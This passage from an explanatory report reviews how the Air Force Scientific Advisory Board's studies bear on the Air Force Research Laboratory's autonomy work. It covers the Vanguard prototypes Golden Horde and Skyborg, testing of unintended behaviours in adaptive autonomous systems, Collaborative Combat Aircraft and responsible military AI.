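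The Air Force buys that software separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete for orders, and three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received the first production awards. The Air Force will choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It says it will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs. A supplier could therefore be paid less if pilots find the aircraft too demanding, which gives companies a stronger reason to reduce pilots' workload than an advisory report would.

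Both designs have now fired missiles. A YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. On December 2, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics aircraft had since launched one from its internal bay. These launches are important steps toward a usable weapon, but they don't show that a fighter pilot can manage several such aircraft in combat.

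The laboratory has continued its autonomy tests. AFWERX and Joby Aviation demonstrated autonomous flight with a Cessna 208B, a small utility plane, during a Pacific exercise in July 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command. A year later the command announced that the laboratory had used a neural network to control a satellite in orbit. Neither test involved a fighter pilot directing an uncrewed wingman, so they provide little evidence about the problem at the center of the 2024 review.

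One part of the program does closely match an item on the board's list, which was to look for gaps in architectures. In February 2026 the Air Force validated an open architecture for the aircraft, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The government owns the design, which is meant to let any supplier's autonomy software run on any of the aircraft. The Air Force was already planning open systems before the review, since the 2024 terms of reference describe open mission systems as part of the plan, and its announcements do not credit the board for the architecture.

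## What the board's published studies say about the laboratory's autonomy research

The board's studies are its published judgments closest to the laboratory's autonomy research, although they are not reviews. The public can read a few conclusions from some studies but only the questions from others.

### The portfolio study of 2018

In the broadest of these studies, the board told the Air Force to "substantially refocus" its $2.6 billion science and technology portfolio, Inside Defense reported. The aim was to keep, and in some cases regain, a technological lead over potential adversaries and to prepare for conflicts in the 2030s. The advice covered basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, the stage at which researchers build and test prototypes. The board also wanted the Air Force to reallocate some of its spending on later development and testing.

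This was almost certainly the 2018 study "Maintaining Technology Superiority for the USAF", which had the same subject and time frame. George Muellner led the study. He was a retired lieutenant general who had managed the early Joint Strike Fighter program and later headed a defense division at Boeing. The Department of the Air Force set aside two hours for the results in a closed session on June 14, 2018, and the board finished a classified report late that year.

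The panel was asked to recommend roadmaps for developing critical technologies and to propose changes in research and acquisition that would mature and transition them quickly (Sherman, 2018, *AFSAB Eyes Options to Rework USAF's $2.5B S&T Portfolio for Threats*). These instructions were more specific than the published advice. Autonomy was an obvious candidate for a roadmap, but no finding about it seems to be public.

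"Refocus" is a judgment on the mix of projects, and each project could still be good. The reviews of that period were less suited to reaching such a conclusion. The board's website then described each review as covering a single directorate, with nearly all of the laboratory's research reviewed every four years, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scientific Advisory Board to Wrap Up 2020 Studies* (2020). The cycle reported for directed energy in 2010 was shorter, at two years. A team reviewing one directorate could say that its work was out of balance, but could not easily say that the Air Force should move money from that directorate to another. The advice was also for the Air Force as a whole, since the laboratory runs much of the portfolio but does not set the size of its own budget.

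The Air Force's closest thing to a response is its 2030 Science and Technology Strategy, released in April 2019. *New Air Force S&T Strategy Charts Major Management Reforms* (Schwarber, 2019) reports that Secretary Heather Wilson ordered the strategy soon after taking office in 2017 and paired it with the board's work. Because the two ran in parallel, we can't tell which of the strategy's ideas came from the board.

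In the strategy, the Air Force said that the laboratory's division into technical directorates suited steady improvement better than "transformational" technology. It also complained that the heads of its major commands outranked its senior scientists and pulled research toward near-term needs. It planned to appoint a chief technology officer and to manage at least 20 percent of the research budget of about $3 billion separately for transformational work, which came to at least $600 million a year. Two of the five areas for this work included autonomy. One covered machine learning and human-machine teaming, and the other swarms and "collaborative autonomy", in which machines coordinate with each other.

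### The Vanguard study of 2020

The strategy also created Vanguard programs, which are large, time-limited prototype projects meant to move quickly into operational use. The Air Force announced the first three in November 2019. Golden Horde was to make bombs and decoys cooperate in flight, and Skyborg was to develop software for uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. The third, Navigation Technology Satellite-3, was an experimental satellite.

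The Air Force had chosen these three through an initial process and wanted a more formal one, so it asked the board for a "quick look" study. *Air Force Communications in the Future Operating Environment* (2019) includes the study's terms of reference and also covers two longer studies. The panel was to ask the laboratory, the acquisition staff and the operating commands what they wanted from Vanguards. It would then examine how other government bodies and companies choose, track, transition or end complex prototype programs, and compare the best of these practices with how the Air Force had selected "one or two" of the first Vanguards.

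The terms of reference do not name the cases. Two of the three programs involved autonomy, so a panel that used two cases must have included at least one autonomy program. If it used only one case, it may have picked the satellite.

The board presented its recommendations in September 2020 at a virtual meeting open to the public, something it rarely does. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the board's main advice was to make the Vanguard approach more concrete and repeatable, and to drop programs that do not work out. This advice concerns how the Air Force and the laboratory manage prototypes, not the technical quality of Golden Horde or Skyborg.

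#### Why a good prototype may go nowhere

A successful test shows that a technology can work. The technology becomes a program of record only if an acquisition office takes it over, a command wants it more than other things it could buy, and the Air Force finds money for it outside the research budget. The Air Force plans its budgets well over a year ahead, so a prototype that succeeds in the spring may already have missed the next one. The prototype may also need years more work before it is safe to store, easy to maintain and hard to jam.

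Golden Horde ran into several of these problems the year after the board's study. On May 25, 2021, two F-16s released six modified Small Diameter Bombs over New Mexico, according to Defense News (2021). The bombs formed a radio network with each other and a ground station, which sent them a new target in flight. Two then struck one target at the same moment while two others attacked separate targets. The test met all three of the program's objectives.

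Ten days later General Arnold Bunch, the head of Air Force Materiel Command, said that Golden Horde would not become a program of record for the time being. The Air Force had shown that the bombs could cooperate, but it would run simulations to learn what it stood to gain from the system before deciding whether to pay for it.

Suppose an ordinary bomb costs $40,000 and the equipment for cooperation adds $20,000. Six cooperating bombs then cost as much as nine ordinary ones, so the equipment is worth buying only if the six do more damage than the nine would. They might if the enemy moves its launchers while the bombs are in the air, but the nine ordinary bombs would probably be the better buy against fixed buildings.

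Funding was also a problem because some in Congress thought Golden Horde too mature for research money, according to Defense Daily's *No Plans to Add New Vanguards in Short Term, AFRL Commander Says*. Yet the program was not yet justified for funding outside the research budget. The laboratory gave up a planned demonstration of the bombs with cooperative decoys, for which a Georgia Tech research company had received an $85 million contract in 2019. It turned instead to "Colosseum", a simulated arena where companies could test software without tying it to a particular weapon.

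#### Why the board wanted programs to end

The published summary does not explain the advice to drop failing programs, but the case for it is strong. Vanguards are risky by design, so some can be expected to fail. If none is ever canceled, either the Air Force is choosing safe projects or the failures are still using money and engineers that new projects need. The people running a program are also poorly placed to judge when to stop, especially after they have spent tens of millions of dollars and promised results to a general.

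It helps to set the criteria before the work starts. For Golden Horde, "the bombs hit their targets" would have been a weak criterion, because the program met it and still had no path to fielding. A better one might have been that, by a set date, simulations show a clear advantage over ordinary bombs, and that the weapons office has put money in its budget plan. The panel was asked for metrics covering both selection and later management, but any it proposed do not appear to be public.

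Strict criteria can also end a program just before someone finds another use for its technology. This is less of a problem if the Air Force keeps using what it learned after the program ends. Bunch took this view, saying that parts of Golden Horde might go into other weapons and that "not all Vanguards" would reach the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*.

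#### The response

The laboratory said in the spring of 2020, before the public presentation, that the board's quick look would help shape how it chose and managed Vanguards. AFRL's *After a Year of Successes, Air Force Continues to Advance S&T Strategy* (2020) lists other changes. An acquisition executive was now responsible for each Vanguard, which addresses the lack of an owner. A new Transformational Capabilities Office managed the experiments, and a process called WARTECH brought operators and technologists together to rank proposed demonstrations. Most of this was under way before the board reported, so the board can't take credit for it.

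In September 2021 the laboratory's commander, Major General Heather Pringle, told reporters that the laboratory needed to "complete or transition or conclude" its Vanguards before adding more. It had four at the time and had earlier thought it might run as many as six. This is close to what the board had advised, although Pringle did not mention the board and a limited budget could have led to the same decision.

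In November 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force official, said that Skyborg and Golden Horde would close and move into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine described both as "graduating". The word fits Skyborg well, because the laboratory had built piloting software that could run on different aircraft, and the new program needed it. It overstates what happened to Golden Horde, whose lessons were going mainly into Colosseum, which engineers would use to design future weapons.

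The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the whole Pentagon, later took a more enthusiastic view of the Vanguards. It recommended that the Pentagon place large bets more often through programs like them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Success With CCA Points Way to Greater Innovation, Board Says*. The two boards' advice is compatible, because the Pentagon can afford more large bets if it stops funding the ones that have failed.

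### The study of unintended behaviors

The board's other autonomy study of 2020 examined how the Air Force could understand and avoid unintended behaviors in highly adaptable autonomous systems. The background section of its terms of reference mentions failures of self-driving cars and airport luggage systems. It also warns that an adaptable system can behave in more ways than anyone can check, much as Zacharias had told Congress in 2015. Even 30 yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. An enemy can make the problem worse by feeding the system false data.

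The panel had to collect past failures, sort them by cause, and review theories for estimating the risk of logic errors in software with a nearly infinite number of states. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board also asked which kinds of software make errors easier to detect and which design methods make testing easier. It wanted safeguards for systems in use that went "beyond simple run-time limiters". A limiter enforces a fixed bound, such as a minimum altitude, so it would not stop a drone from circling the wrong village at a permitted height.

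The board's answers to these questions are much harder to find than the questions themselves. The board discussed the results on November 6, 2020, but Air & Space Forces Magazine, which called the analysis "secretive", reported none of them. The last item in the terms of reference was to identify promising areas of research, so the findings probably mattered to the laboratory, though the panel did not have to evaluate the laboratory's existing work.

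#### Evidence the panel heard

Some of the evidence is public. Two researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, briefed the panel on February 10, 2020. Their slides, *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020), present their own recommendations, some of which the board may have rejected.

The main argument is that testers can try only a few situations and must infer how a system will behave in the rest, which requires knowing what causes its decisions. The briefing gives the example of a vehicle that has to stay on the road. Testers might vary the color contrast of the road's edge, find that the vehicle always avoids the edge, and conclude that it detects edges well. But if the vehicle is really reacting to a rise in the ground, that conclusion is wrong even though the test results are accurate,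 and the vehicle may drive straight off a road whose edge is flat and brightly painted.

For this reason Wojton and Porter favored software built from separate modules. One module might find edges, the next assemble them into shapes and a third identify the object. Engineers can then check each module in turn and estimate how an error in the first would spread to the others. A single large neural network has no such separate steps, and testers would need much more data to work out how it makes decisions. However, a modular system may perform worse than a network trained as a whole, a drawback the slides do not discuss at length.

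The researchers also wanted programs to record a system's internal decisions from early development until it leaves service. Such a record could show that a drone turned left because it mistook a shadow for a wall, while a flight recorder might show only the turn. Safeguards can use the same data during flight to warn a human supervisor or detect an attack on the software. However, an enemy could target every place where the Air Force collects or stores these data, so the researchers called for secure handling from end to end.

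The researchers argued that human supervision was not enough by itself, citing Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft and a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona. They expected human-machine teams to be a major source of unexpected behavior, and advised testing them with representative groups of operators. They also noted that the laboratory had developed a measure of whether people intend to rely on a machine. This acknowledgment of useful research came from outside witnesses, not from the board.

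The briefing's strongest doubts were about systems that keep learning after they enter service. The entire planned F-35A fleet would have to fly for 200 years to match the practice that OpenAI Five, a program that plays a video game, needed to beat the world champions. But OpenAI Five practiced in simulation, and a drone could do the same before it flew, which weakens the objection. The briefing's stronger objection, which Zacharias had also raised, is that learning can make earlier tests out of date. The researchers suggested quick checks by troops in the field, more thorough ones by specialists, and formal recertification when the whole fleet receives an upgrade.

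### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and responsible AI

The 2022 study of Collaborative Combat Aircraft applied some of these questions to a particular program. The panel examined how the aircraft could operate effectively with piloted ones. It used the department's plans for future air combat to identify the technology the aircraft would need and the risks involved. It also compared ways of dividing tasks between the pilot and the software, explored how to test the result, and proposed investments for the near, middle and longer term.

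That list comes from the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023), an abstract that describes the work but not the conclusions. Readers must contact the board's offices for those. The panel compared different roles for the pilot, but we don't know which one it preferred. The proposed investments may have included research at the laboratory, which the abstract does not mention.

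At a conference in September 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said he had asked the board how much autonomy the first aircraft could carry "with confidence" (Tirpak, *USAF's CCA Strategy Takes Shape*). Aircraft with too little autonomy would be of little use in combat, but aiming for too much might make the software late or unreliable.

Kendall may have been referring to the 2022 study or to the laboratory review that the board was then preparing for 2024. He already leaned toward caution and wanted to limit the software to what the aircraft needed, because complicated software had delayed military programs for decades. But he also wanted at least two of the aircraft for each crewed fighter, and preferably more. That favored more capable software, because a pilot can direct more aircraft only if each needs less attention.

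The Air Force went ahead with the program and forecast spending $5.8 billion on it over five years. Kendall supported the idea anyway, so this doesn't show that the Air Force was following the board. The laboratory's commander at the time, Brigadier General Scott Cain, cited Skyborg as a model of transition, saying that the laboratory had developed the piloting software in just four years. That is the laboratory's own account of its success, and nothing in the board's abstract supports or contradicts it.

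The board gave more definite public advice in its study of responsible AI in combat. It considered how to "deploy AI at speed and scale" while respecting the Pentagon's ethical principles, the law of armed conflict and wider public concerns. It made four recommendations, including one to invest in physical and digital infrastructure, Inside Defense reported.

Without the right infrastructure, the Air Force can't easily check that it has used AI responsibly. Suppose a program that recommends targets mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher. To find out why, investigators need the images it was given, the exact version of the software and enough computing power to run the case again. The laboratory could build some of this infrastructure, such as test environments, but the recommendation was addressed to the Air Force as a whole.
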